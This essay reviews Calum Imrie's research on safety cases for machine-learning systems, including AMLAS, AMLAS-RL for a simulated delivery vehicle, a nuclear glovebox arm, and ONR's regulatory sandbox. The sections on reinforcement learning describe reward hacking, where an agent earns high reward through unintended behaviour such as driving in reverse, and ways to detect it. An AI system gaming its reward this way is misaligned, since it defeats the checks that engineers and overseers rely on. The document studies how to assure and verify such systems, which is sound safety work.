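# Calum Imrie on safety cases for systems that use machine learning

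## What is a safety case, and what does Calum Imrie say about them?

Calum Imrie is a robotics researcher at the University of York who works on how engineers can justify trusting a machine whose behaviour comes from machine learning. Imrie and colleagues argue that its developers should fix the safety requirements first, collect evidence during training, testing and verification, and connect that evidence to the requirements in an explicit argument. The argument and the evidence together make up a safety case. Imrie also sees limits to what a safety case can establish, because robots sometimes behave in ways nobody foresaw.

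Imrie came to safety from swarm robotics, the study of groups of simple robots that coordinate through local interactions. In one experiment in Imrie's Edinburgh PhD thesis, *Robustness of Interaction Control in Robot Swarms* (2021), a simulated swarm had to gather energy, and each robot could sense the whole environment. The swarm did well with one energy source but worse as the number of sources grew. It avoided this decline when the robots evolved bodies that took in less information.

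In 2021 Imrie joined the York group that is now the Centre for Assuring Autonomy, in which the university and Lloyd's Register Foundation are partners, according to the foundation's page *Centre for Assuring Autonomy*. He says in *Staff Spotlight Dr Calum Imrie* (2026), an interview for the university, that one of his main interests is the assurance of robots and intelligent systems. This includes assurance practices for reinforcement learning, in which a software agent learns by trial and error from a reward signal.

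Imrie says in the interview that predicting emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions among parts, is "incredibly difficult, if not impossible", both in swarms and within a single robot, where a vision system and a learned controller interact. Researchers can roughly measure how much emergence a system shows. Imrie would like to use these measures to monitor deployed systems, so that a high reading at least prompts someone to investigate.

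### The safety case and its notation

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as a set of evidence plus "a clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. The context matters because evidence that a truck is safe inside a fenced quarry does little to support the claim that it is safe in a town.

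Safety cases have their roots in the nuclear industry of the 1950s, and they spread in Britain after the North Sea oil platform Piper Alpha was lost on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Thompson and Taylor (2018) recount in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* that the Cullen Inquiry into the disaster made 106 recommendations, the first of which was that regulation should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reported in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) that those regulations put some of the inquiry's main recommendations into effect. Barrell (1992), who ran the HSE's offshore division at the time, remarked that it often takes a major accident to make industry and government examine their rules closely.

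A safety case for a real installation is long, and a reader can lose track of which evidence supports which claim. In the early 1990s, researchers at York developed Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way to draw the argument as a diagram. The current definition of GSN is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

For example, the diagram for a factory press that could crush an operator's hand might start with the goal "the press is acceptably safe to operate". A goal is GSN's word for a claim. Below it is a strategy, "argue over each hazard in turn", which describes the reasoning that leads from the claim to smaller claims. One of these is the goal "no single component failure can close the press on a hand", which is supported by a solution, GSN's word for a reference to a piece of evidence. Here the evidence is a fault tree, an analysis of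 the combinations of failures that could produce the hazard.

Two more elements, contexts and assumptions, attach to the side of this chain. A context gives the information readers need to interpret a claim or strategy, in this case the list of hazards the engineers identified. An assumption is a statement that the engineers deliberately leave unsupported, such as "the list contains every credible hazard".

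A sceptical reviewer would question the assumption. Suppose a maintenance worker can reach into the press from behind and nobody put that on the list. Every box in the diagram below the assumption could then be correct and the press would still be dangerous. SCSC acknowledges that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true, and says the notation is valuable because it lets other people see the reasoning well enough to attack it.

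### Why machine learning strains the older methods

With conventional software, engineers write a detailed specification of what the program should do and then check the program against it. Paterson and colleagues point out that in machine learning, developers largely replace this specification with a set of examples. In supervised learning, the most common kind, each example pairs an input $x$ with a label $y$, such as a photograph labelled "stop sign". The developers assume that some unknown function $f$ produced the labels, and training searches for a function $h$ that approximates $f$.

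Developers use machine learning because nobody can write $f$ down, so there is no written definition to check $h$ against. Nobody can test every input either, because a single high-definition video frame contains more than six million numbers, and a camera on a public road will record combinations of weather, light and clutter that no dataset contains. Machine learning also involves steps that conventional software development does not, such as collecting and augmenting data or choosing training settings, and a mistake in any of them can affect how the finished model behaves. Paterson and colleagues conclude that the established safety methods for software do not apply to learned components. Their conclusion is stronger than some of the literature they review, which includes proposals to adapt the existing road-vehicle standard, ISO 26262.

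### The six stages of AMLAS

York's method for building a safety case for a machine learning component is AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Engineers work through six stages alongside normal development, and return to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem. Each stage has an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks. The engineers fill the blanks with the documents, data and test results from that stage, and the six completed diagrams together form the component's safety case. Paterson and colleagues illustrate this with a detector that finds stop signs in video from a self-driving car.

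Stage one is scoping. From the hazards of the whole car, the engineers work out what the detector must achieve, without yet mentioning machine learning. They ask how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and then take into account how many signs the car will meet, how many frames it gets of each one and how much room it needs to brake. The output is a set of safety requirements for the component:

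- It detects a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames where one exists within 80 metres.
- The probability that it reports a sign that is not there is below 1% in each frame.
- It places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

These go into the pattern's top claim, that the component meets its allocated requirements in the defined environment. The claim rests on an explicit assumption that the wider safety process chose the right requirements. Even in a toy example, the requirements need careful wording. If one reads the 95% as an average over all frames, a detector could pass while missing one sign in twenty altogether, which is far worse for the car than missing an occasional frame of every sign.

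In the second stage, the engineers translate these requirements into ones that a machine-learning team can build and test against. The example uses mean average precision, a standard score that combines missed objects, false alarms and errors of position, and sets the minimum at 0.90. The score must also hold across listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. In the argument for this stage, the engineers have to show that the new requirements capture the original ones, as Paterson and colleagues accept. This looks like one of the harder steps to defend, because good results on some components of the score can hide a bad result on another, and because the score measures position by the overlap of boxes in the image, while the original requirement was in metres.

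Data management comes third. The engineers write requirements for the data under four headings: relevance to the place of use, accuracy of the labels, balance between classes, and completeness, meaning coverage of the listed conditions. They then produce separate datasets for development, the developers' own tests and later verification. In the example, the photographs come from Germany and the car will drive in Britain, so the team has to remove signs not found on British roads. Heavy rain is scarce in the data, so the team adds synthetic images. The listed levels of the six conditions give 1,728 combinations, and completeness in the example requires samples of every viable one. The results support the claim that the data are sufficient.

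The fourth stage, model learning, produces the model, a log of design decisions, and the internal test results. Several candidates may pass the tests, and the team must then choose between a model that misses slightly fewer signs and one that raises slightly fewer false alarms. The log records the reason for the choice and becomes evidence for the claim that the development was sound.

In verification, the fifth stage, people who did not build the model test it on data its developers have not seen. They look for conditions that might make it fail, such as fog combined with a half-hidden sign in low light. They may also use formal verification to prove mathematically that a property holds, although current methods do not scale to many of the networks that industry uses. In an illustrative plot, Paterson and colleagues show the detector's score falling as simulated fog thickens, until it drops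 below the required 0.90 at a fog level of 0.5. If the car will not normally meet fog that thick, the engineers can argue that the robustness requirement holds. The verification results support the claim that each machine-learning safety requirement is satisfied.

The last stage is deployment. The engineers record what they assumed about the hardware, software and surroundings, test the model on the real platform, and set up monitoring. In the example, the car's computer needs a lighter software library, which stores the network's weights less precisely, so the team reruns the verification tests. The engineers claim at this stage that the safety requirements still hold once the component is part of the system, and this must stay true for as long as the system is in use. Paterson and colleagues mention a decision-support system for prostate cancer diagnosis whose deployment revealed hazardous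 conditions that the designers had not identified, so the team returned to its original hazard analysis.

The stop-sign detector is a worked example, so it shows what an AMLAS argument looks like but does not test whether AMLAS makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues cite applications to emergency braking, wildfire alerts and sepsis treatment as some evidence that the method is usable. Their open questions include how to define precise metrics for the safety requirements and how to justify the data criteria on safety grounds. These questions are central to stages two and three.

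### Reinforcement learning

AMLAS mainly addresses supervised learning, while Imrie's own contribution concerns reinforcement learning, which has no set of labelled examples. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Its policy, usually written $\pi$, gives the probability of taking each available action in each state. The aim of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

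That objective does not include safety, so Safe-RL researchers add it, for example by assigning penalties to unsafe events and requiring the expected total penalty to stay below a threshold. In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) consider these techniques useful but say they do not provide systematic assurance across the whole of development. An agent may also learn reward hacking, where it scores well on the reward function through behaviour the designers did not want, in which case a high reward is poor evidence of safety. The paper's adaptation of AMLAS, AMLAS-RL, keeps the six stages but changes what developers produce in some of them.

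### Which of these views are Imrie's own

Imrie has not set out a theory of safety cases in any single work. White Rose Research Online's *Items where authors include "Imrie, Calum Corrie"* lists nine papers, all technical and all co-authored. In one of them, *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (2024), Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues combine checks on an imperfect neural network with a mathematical model of the system to derive a controller with guarantees. This method for building controllers fits the general position, but the paper is not a statement about safety cases.

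The July 2026 interview is the most direct source because it gives Imrie's own words. It is good evidence of Imrie's views on emergent behaviour and of Imrie's worry that deploying a system can change its surroundings in ways the assurance process never covered. Imrie gives autonomous ships as an example. But Imrie does not use the phrase "safety case" in the interview or explain how to build one.

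Imrie came closer to the subject the year before, when he presented a project on a robot arm for nuclear gloveboxes at a forum of Britain's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority on 17 June 2025. Someone in the audience asked about destructive testing, which means deliberately running tests in which the system fails. According to *Assuring AI in nuclear decommissioning*, a blog post he co-wrote (Imrie and Stefanakos, 2025), Imrie replied that these tests are "invaluable" because the data help engineers build rigorous assurance arguments and demonstrate that they understand how the system behaves. The post paraphrases his reply rather than quoting it.

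The fog example suggests why Imrie would think so. Passing every test in light fog doesn't show how a detector will perform in thicker fog. If engineers test it in thicker and thicker fog until it fails, they learn roughly where the limit is and can restrict their safety claim to conditions within that limit.

The AMLAS-RL paper contains by far the fullest statement of the position. It has five authors: Imrie, Ioannis Stefanakos, Sepeedeh Shahbeigi, Richard Hawkins and Simon Burton. Imrie is the first author, so it seems fair to attribute its main thesis to Imrie, if not every sentence. York colleagues developed AMLAS itself, and Imrie did not co-write the 2025 journal article. The evidence that Imrie accepts AMLAS is indirect but decent. AMLAS-RL builds on it, and in the interview Imrie describes a planned partnership with the company DNV to adapt the centre's existing assurance methods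 to the energy sector. An objection to the stop-sign detector's blended score is therefore an objection to Paterson and colleagues, and it applies to Imrie only if AMLAS-RL repeats that step.

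## How does the method turn training and test results into a safety argument?

Imrie and colleagues demonstrate AMLAS-RL on a simulated delivery vehicle whose learned policy sets the speed of both wheels. Because the policy controls everything the vehicle does, the vehicle's safety requirements also serve as requirements for the policy. They therefore don't need to be translated in the second stage, the step that gave the stop-sign detector its blended score. A policy that controlled only the steering would need its own requirements.

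Judging a vehicle's actions is harder because a single action is seldom safe or unsafe by itself. A detector is right or wrong about each frame, but whether a left turn is harmless or starts a crash depends on what the policy does next. Imrie and colleagues therefore judge safety over whole sequences of actions. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) supports this choice: checking how a policy's output responds to its input is not enough, because the policy and its environment keep affecting each other over time.

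### The vehicle and its requirements

The vehicle has to carry goods to a destination across an area with one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all in random positions. It has three rings of 16 range sensors, one ring each for the destination, the zones and the obstacle. It starts with 250 units of energy and uses one unit per timestep, whatever it does.

The team's hazard analysis found that about 20 timesteps in total inside unsafe zones would put the goods at substantial risk. A crash would also endanger the staff who have to go out and recover the damaged vehicle. These findings lead to three requirements:

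- The vehicle reaches the destination with energy left, with a probability of at least 0.6.
- It spends no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones.
- It collides with the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1.

The original wording of the collision requirement is ambiguous (the vehicle will not collide "on any mission with probability of 0.1"), but the formal property the team later checks sets 0.1 as the maximum.

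### Plans in place of datasets

The third stage of AMLAS produces fixed datasets. A reinforcement learning agent generates its own data by acting, so in AMLAS-RL the engineers instead write a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan. The four headings for data requirements are kept but redefined. If the agent trains in a simulator, accuracy means that the simulator reproduces the real dynamics, and completeness means that it covers the operating environment. Relevance means that the simulated sensor inputs match those of the deployed system. Balance means that the agent explores widely and revisits states where that helps.

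Imrie and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between stages three and four is blurry. The developers design the reward function in stage four, but it influences which states the agent visits and so affects the data that stage three is supposed to govern.

For the vehicle, the training plan specifies 500 episodes in the Safety-Gymnasium simulator. Each episode ends when the vehicle arrives, crashes or has driven for 500 timesteps. That limit is twice what its energy would allow, to give it more time to explore. The developers test the vehicle in 1,000 random trials. A separate verification team plans 500 random trials, 250 trials that start between 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the obstacle, and a model-checking exercise.

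The developers do not see the verification plan while they build the policy. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) explain that the original method keeps verification data from developers because people who can see it tend to fix those particular samples and neglect the general problem. This protection weakens when the process is repeated. Once the verification team reports that the vehicle performs poorly near the obstacle, the developers will presumably train it there, and the same 250 trials become a weaker test. The verification team would need new scenarios for each round.

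### The reward function and reward hacking

At each timestep the agent receives the reward

$$R_t = \beta\,(D_{t-1} - D_t) - c_t$$

where $D_t$ is the distance to the destination, $\beta$ is a constant, and $c_t$ is a cost of 0.1 in an unsafe zone or 10 for a collision. (The paper prints the costs as negative numbers and then subtracts them, which would reward the vehicle for crashing. This is almost certainly a misprint, given how rarely the trained vehicle crashes.)

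If later rewards count in full, the progress terms over a whole mission add up to $\beta$ times the distance gained, so the agent cannot gain reward by driving back and forth. The penalties fit the requirements less well. One collision carries the same penalty as 100 timesteps in unsafe zones, so, leaving aside the progress lost in a crash, one extra percentage point of collision risk lowers the expected reward as much as one extra timestep in a zone. Collisions endanger recovery staff, while time in a zone endangers cargo, and nothing in the requirements supports this exchange rate between them. The penalty is also no larger for the twenty-first timestep in a zone than for the first, although the requirement sets a limit of 20.

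An agent can thus earn a high reward while breaking a requirement, and Imrie and colleagues treat reward mainly as a sign of whether the agent is learning. For verification, they want problem-specific measures and scenarios that could expose reward hacking. Their example is a vehicle that has learned to drive everywhere in reverse. It could earn an excellent reward and still endanger the goods, depending on how it carries them.

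However, the vehicle's verification plan contains no test for this. The team would look for it in the last stage, where a log of faulty behaviour records sequences of actions. If they found a dangerous action in the log, the engineers could add a shield, which replaces the policy's chosen action with a predefined safe one.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to check robot policies, describes a more direct test. Engineers score the same runs twice, once with the measure used in training and once with a panel of measures not used in training. A policy that has really improved does well on both. For the delivery vehicle, the panel might include jolts to the cargo. The vehicle's general verification trials are a weak version of this test because they measure the same quantities as the internal trials, in the same simulator.

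### The results

| Test | Trials | Reached destination with energy left | Average time in unsafe zones (timesteps) | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | | at least 60% | no more than 20 on a mission | at most 10% |
| Internal test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| General verification | 500 | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
| Starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 5,000, to build the model | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

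The internal collision figure cannot be a simple count, because 7.56% of 1,000 is not a whole number.

Imrie and colleagues conclude from the general trials and the model checking that the vehicle meets its requirements. Near the obstacle, however, it fails the requirements on arrival and on unsafe time, so they advise returning to the data stage to re-examine all three plans. For the stop-sign detector, engineers could limit their safety claim to fog below a certain thickness. A similar limit would be less useful for the vehicle, because it can drive close to the obstacle during a mission, wherever it starts.

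About a third of the missions in every row of the table must have ended with an empty battery, since a trial can otherwise end only in arrival or a collision. The paper does not discuss this. In the internal test, successful missions finished with 161 units of energy left on average, so they took about 89 timesteps. The vehicles that ran out had nearly three times as long, so many of them were probably stuck or going in circles. This matters for the cargo because the count of unsafe time stops when the battery is empty. If a vehicle is stranded inside an unsafe zone, its goods stay there until somebody fetches them, and the averages leave that time out.

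### A reconstructed argument

The paper contains no completed GSN argument for the vehicle. The argument below is reconstructed from the paper's results and the verification pattern in the guidance by Hawkins and colleagues.

- Top goal: the driving policy meets its three safety requirements in the defined environment.
- Assumption: the hazard analysis led to the right requirements.
- Strategy: argue over each requirement, using random trials and model checking.
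- Goal: the vehicle arrives with energy left on at least 60% of missions. Solution: 60.8% in trials, 60.4% from model checking.
- Goal: the vehicle never spends more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones. Solution: averages of 15.51 and 17.52.
- Goal: the vehicle collides on at most 10% of missions. Solution: 5.4% in trials, 5.8% from model checking.
- Goal: the verification was independent of the development. Solution: the verification log.
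- Goal: the simulator represents the real operating conditions. No evidence yet.
- Goal: the formal model represents the policy's behaviour. No evidence yet.

The trials near the obstacle already defeat the top goal. If a retrained policy passed them and every other result stayed the same, the argument's success would depend on how well each solution supports its goal. The intervals below are not in the paper, but were calculated from its percentages using the usual approximation, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed rate and $n$ the number of trials.

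The collision goal has the best results. The vehicle hit the obstacle in 27 of 500 random trials, which gives a 95% interval for the collision rate of about 3.4% to 7.4%, well below the limit. The result is weaker near the obstacle, where 19 collisions in 250 trials give an interval of about 4.3% to 10.9%.

The evidence for the arrival goal is much weaker. A rate of 60.8% in 500 trials has an interval of about 56.5% to 65.1%, so the true rate could easily be 58%. If it is 60.8%, the team would need about 10,000 trials for an even chance of showing with 95% confidence that it exceeds 60%, and about 23,000 for an 80% chance. The reported failure near the obstacle is just as uncertain, since 57.6% of 250 trials has an interval of about 51.5% to 63.7%. The team could easily run more simulated trials, but a better policy would help far more. If the true rate were 70%, about 60 trials would give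 the same even chance of showing that it exceeds 60%.

The evidence on unsafe time does not match the goal, because the requirement limits each mission and the team reports an average over missions. In an extreme case, if 73% of missions spent 21 timesteps in the zones and the rest spent none, the average would be 15.3, slightly better than the reported one, yet most missions would break the requirement. The near-obstacle average of 23.48 can only arise if some of those missions went over 20 timesteps, and random starts will sometimes put the vehicle near the obstacle too. The objection to the detector's blended score, that a good average can hide dangerous cases, therefore applies to AMLAS-RL's example after all, in its measure of unsafe time.

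Counting the missions that exceed 20 timesteps would fix this. The engineers would also have to say how many such missions they can tolerate, because no number of trials can show that a mission will never exceed the limit. Even 500 missions without a violation would be consistent with a true violation rate of about 0.6%.

### What the model checking adds

For model checking, the verification team reduces the simulated runs to a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the present one. A state records whether the vehicle is travelling, inside an unsafe zone, crashed or at its destination, along with its remaining energy and its distances from the obstacle and the unsafe zones. The team estimates the transition probabilities from 5,000 trials, and the program PRISM uses them to compute how likely the vehicle is to arrive or to crash.

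This looks like a second, independent line of support. However, because energy falls by one at every timestep, the energy value in a state also fixes the time. Let $N$ be the number of trials, $n_t(s)$ the number in state $s$ at time $t$, and $n_t(s,s')$ the number that then move to $s'$. If the model matches the trials at time $t$, its probability for $s'$ one step later is

$$\sum_s \frac{n_t(s)}{N}\cdot\frac{n_t(s,s')}{n_t(s)} = \frac{n_{t+1}(s')}{N}$$

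which is the proportion of trials that were actually in $s'$. So a model with the same starting proportions reproduces the trials at every step, and its 60.4% is simply the share of the 5,000 trials that reached the destination. If the team grouped energy values into bands to keep the model small, the result could differ a little, but the difference would be approximation error. As a plain count of 5,000 trials, 60.4% has an interval of about 59.0% to 61.8%, which still includes rates below the requirement.

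Model checking could contribute more if the team checked other properties. Imrie and colleagues suggest that it might reveal a policy's preference for staying close to objects along certain paths, and that building the model makes engineers explore the problem. The property the team uses for unsafe time yields an average and has no threshold to pass or fail. The team could also add a counter of unsafe timesteps to each state and compute the probability that the count exceeds 20.

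There is also a mistake in the formal properties, which swap two state labels. The state definition uses 2 for a collision and 3 for arrival, but the properties use 2 for arrival and 3 for a collision. As printed, they require the vehicle to crash on at least 60% of missions and to arrive on at most 10%. The reported results make sense only with the labels corrected, so the mistake is probably in the text and not in the computation. Hawkins and colleagues require engineers to justify in writing that each formal property expresses the original requirement, and a reviewer who checked that justification line by line should notice the swap.

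The goals about the simulator and the formal model remain open. The original guidance also leaves both undeveloped, although it describes them as necessary to the argument. The vehicle exists only in Safety-Gymnasium, so the simulator matches its operating environment perfectly, but engineers of a real vehicle could not assume such a match. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), which shares two co-authors with AMLAS-RL, has since addressed this kind of gap. It analyses the causes of uncertainty in assurance arguments for autonomous systems and proposes extensions that may narrow the gaps.

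### Earlier and parallel work

In an earlier paper, *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, Bragg and Habli (2018) drew a GSN safety argument for a reinforcement learning system that keeps learning in use. Its top goal, that the system is acceptably safe, rests on four others: the system is in a safe configuration, it can safely change its behaviour in response to what it learns, it can safely move into a fail-safe state if it has to, and that state is safe. They left the supporting evidence for later work.

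Imrie and colleagues describe Bragg and Habli's 2018 argument as high-level theory and their own method as a concrete process, which is fair. But the 2018 argument addresses systems that keep learning after deployment, which the delivery vehicle does not do. The vehicle's test results describe one fixed policy and would gradually stop applying if the vehicle kept learning. Bragg and Habli also warn that restricting what a system may learn can prevent it from discovering the safest course of action.

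The closest precedent is a safety case for the QCar, a scale-model car. In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, Sivakumar (2024) applied AMLAS to a reinforcement learning controller that other researchers had built. The controller takes the car through a four-way junction without traffic lights. Sivakumar used only the stages for scoping, safety requirements and deployment, and produced ten documents and three completed GSN arguments. One requirement is that the car avoids collisions at least 96% of the time.

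Imrie and colleagues object that this safety case was written after the system was built, whereas AMLAS-RL guides development from the start. This matters because anyone who sets a threshold after seeing the results can choose one that the system already meets. The QCar case also omits the verification stage and relies on the original developers' results, including four junction scenarios. However, Sivakumar did print the finished arguments, so readers can examine every link.

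Other groups have published their own frameworks. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) proposes SAFE-RL and demonstrates it on three small-drone applications. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on hazard analysis and does not cite AMLAS-RL. It adapts STPA, a method that treats accidents as failures to control a whole system rather than as chains of broken parts. Engineers using the method divide a mission into phases, test the trained policy separately in each, and then disturb it with wind, sensor noise or slow actuators until it fails.

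In their example, a simulated drone delivers packages in a forest. It got past a tree in every run in still air and in a wind of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. The delivery vehicle's verification team tried only one range of distances from the obstacle. By testing several ranges in the same way, the team could learn where performance starts to fall.

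Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. That seems too strong. All 20 of their trials in still air succeeded, but this cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Even in those runs the drone came closer to the tree than the required 0.25 metres, which the success rate did not reveal. They acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee finding every way to fail. In response to the results, they added windy stages to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but they left the retrained drone's results for a later paper.

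## What evidence is hard to get for real robots and ships?

Imrie and colleagues' delivery vehicle exists only in a simulator, so they could test it in the same environment it operates in. Several of the same researchers have also worked on a physical machine, a robot arm for cleaning up old nuclear gloveboxes, which are sealed compartments with built-in gloves that let workers handle radioactive material safely. Richard Hawkins led that project, called "Assuring the safe use of AI-enabled autonomy in nuclear Decommissioning" (AID). He says in the University of York's *Showcasing Safe AI in Nuclear Decommissioning* (2025) that reinforcement learning could make this work safer by physically separating people from the material.

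### The glovebox arm

The team built a mock glovebox in York around an industrial arm with a two-finger gripper and two 3D cameras. They 3D-printed "fuel pellets" for the arm to handle and added a makeshift glass wall that can cause visual problems, as Imrie and Stefanakos describe.

For the hazard analysis, the team first did a functional failure analysis, in which they asked how each of the arm's functions could fail in each operating mode and graded the severity of the consequences. They then used SHARD, a method for finding software hazards by asking what would happen if a signal were missing, late or wrong.

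The project's poster gives an example of a hazard. If the arm puts an object of the wrong type into box X, it contaminates the waste there, so box X must contain no such object. This requirement is easy to understand but, like the delivery vehicle's limit on time in unsafe zones, impossible to demonstrate by testing. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the safety consultancy Adelard warns that an AI component "will fail to meet any requirements that are written in absolutes". The engineers would have to state how many misplaced objects they can tolerate, or add a second check on the box.

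Another example on the poster is a joint velocity that is too high but plausible. A simple limit check would reject an impossible velocity but miss this one, and the arm could then hit the glovebox wall. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) bases its risk ratings partly on whether monitors can detect a failure. It rates a failure with a minor effect on safety functions as low risk if monitors can detect it and medium risk if they cannot. A failure with a significant effect is medium risk if detectable and high risk if not.

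The AID analysis assumes that objects are disentangled before the arm handles them, and that the arm does not depend on manual correction or on sensors outside the system. The first assumption leaves a hazard outside the analysis, because a person or another machine has to disentangle the objects inside a contaminated box. A safety case for the whole clean-up would have to cover that work too.

### Why the simulator needs its own evidence

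A reinforcement learning agent needs far more practice than is practical on a real arm, so the team replicated the set-up in the simulator Gazebo. Imrie and Stefanakos say that the safety case must therefore justify the choice of simulator and how the team configured it. The evidence would include the accuracy of the physics engine and the similarity between the simulated glovebox and the real one. If the simulated gripper held a smooth pellet more firmly than the real gripper does, the policy could learn to swing the pellet too fast and still pass every simulated test.

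Adelard doubts that evidence about the simulator would be enough. Even detailed simulations simplify reality, and engineers have little understanding of how small changes in training data alter the resulting model. Adelard therefore expects it to be hard to build confidence in a model trained only on simulated data, and suggests using simulated data to fill gaps in other sources. This is practical for a stop-sign detector because real photographs exist, but an arm that learns by trial and error would drop many pellets while generating real data. As a compromise, the team using the York test rig can train the policy in simulation and then measure how its behaviour differs on the physical arm.

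A simulation that matches a new robot arm may gradually become less accurate as the arm gets older. ONR's *End of project dissemination event for AI regulatory sandboxing pilot* (2023) describes an earlier regulatory pilot in which a robotic glovebox was one of two example applications. One lesson from that pilot was that operators should monitor an AI system for drift, for instance as its motors age.

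In June 2025, Imrie and Stefanakos wrote that they still planned to apply AMLAS to the arm more comprehensively. The published demonstration of AMLAS-RL uses the delivery vehicle instead, so the arm has a hazard analysis and a test rig but no comparable table of results.

### Objections from industry, and the regulator's work since

The project also held a workshop with people from industry, universities and regulators. Attendees asked how to judge whether the data are good enough. They also worried about unpredictable failure modes, cost, and assessors who may lack the skills to review such arguments. These are attendees' views, not findings, but the regulator's later work supports several of them.

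From September 2025 to March 2026, ONR ran a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies examine proposed uses of a technology before deployment. York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy took part, and one event introduced the participants to AMLAS. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports no fundamental reason why the proposed uses would be incompatible with existing regulation. It adds that this is not a formal regulatory position and that whether a given system is safe enough will depend on its detailed design.

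One proposed use was an AI that inspects radiographs of welds for defects. The target is the industry's current standard, a 90% probability of detecting a defect that needs action, at 95% confidence. By the usual calculation, showing this takes a test on 29 defects if the detector finds them all, since $0.9^{29}$ is just under 0.05, or 46 if it misses one. ONR notes that good manufacturing makes real defects scarce, so even this many may be hard to collect for each type of defect. The developers also train and test their models without any images of normal welds, so the tests cannot show how often the system would raise a false alarm on a sound weld, and most of the welds it inspects will be sound.

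Another use closely resembles the AID example. An AI would pick out particular items of nuclear waste by sight so that intermediate-level waste does not end up with low-level waste. ONR reports that the current manual process makes no such errors, while the AI detects about 80% of the items. A separate gamma detector, which uses no AI, would verify the radioactivity of the items the AI identifies. As described, this check would catch items the AI picked out wrongly, but not radioactive items it missed. If the AI is searching for the more radioactive items, the missed ones are dangerous, and the safety case would need the detector to also scan the items the AI did not pick out.

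ONR agrees with the attendees that AI can fail less predictably than traditional software. It also says that the skills a company needs to judge a supplier's AI are currently limited in the nuclear sector, and that regulators need the same combination of AI and application knowledge. ONR (2026) has since announced further training for its inspectors. Cost is harder to settle. Imrie told an industry forum that too little testing could cost more in the end if a large investment brings little or no return. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that autonomous sorting could save more than £400 million in waste storage and disposal, which would pay for a lot of testing if the technology works.

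All of this concerns supervised learning with models that stay fixed after training. ONR left reinforcement learning out of the sandbox, so the sandbox's conclusions give little direct support for the glovebox arm.

Adelard is more pessimistic about AI components, saying that they cannot currently be as reliable as conventional software, partly because engineers learn less from testing them. Engineers can test ordinary software at its boundary values and usually predict what happens between them, but an AI model may fail far from any boundary they would think to test. This limits what Imrie can learn from testing systems until they fail, because a detector that fails at one level of fog and passes at several lower levels could still fail at some level in between.

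Adelard does not rule out AI at nuclear sites. British operators must keep risks "as low as reasonably practicable", and an unreliable component may be acceptable if it removes a larger risk and the rest of the system can tolerate its mistakes. For the glovebox arm, the comparison should include a remotely operated arm, which already keeps workers' hands out of the box. AID's assumptions make the argument harder because they assign every safety responsibility to the autonomous system. Adelard would start with systems that have at most "limited control" and leave full autonomy until later.

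### Restricting what an uncertain robot may do

One way to make a system tolerate an AI's mistakes is to limit the actions the system can take. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for a robot that uses a neural network to work out its location from camera images. Imrie and Scarbro contributed equally to the paper.

They begin by pretending that the robot always knows its true state $s$. For each action $a$, a model checker computes $\sigma(s,a)$, the probability that the robot reaches an unsafe state within a few steps if it takes $a$ now and makes the safest possible choices afterwards. The shield allows the action only if

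$$\sigma(s,a)\le\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is a risk limit that the engineers choose.

Next, the engineers handle errors in perception with a technique called conformal prediction. They run the network on labelled images that it did not see in training, note how low a score it sometimes gives the true state, and use this to set a cut-off. In use, the network outputs every state that scores above the cut-off, and this set contains the true state with a probability of at least $1-\alpha$. The shield then allows an action only if it would be allowed in every state in the set.

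For example, suppose the network cannot distinguish whether a taxiing aircraft is near the left or right edge of the taxiway. Steering either way could be unsafe, so the shield blocks both turns. If going straight is also too risky, the aircraft has no allowed action and is stuck.

Scarbro and colleagues prove a guarantee for the whole journey only for a robot with perfect perception that starts in a safe state and never gets stuck. The probability that it reaches an unsafe state within $T$ steps is then at most

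$$1-(1-\lambda)^{T}.$$

This bound is weak at the tested settings. Even with the strictest limit, $\lambda=0.1$, it only guarantees that the risk over 30 steps is below about 96%. The real risk may be far lower, but a safety case that used the theorem to show that the risk is below 1% would need $\lambda$ to be about 0.0003.

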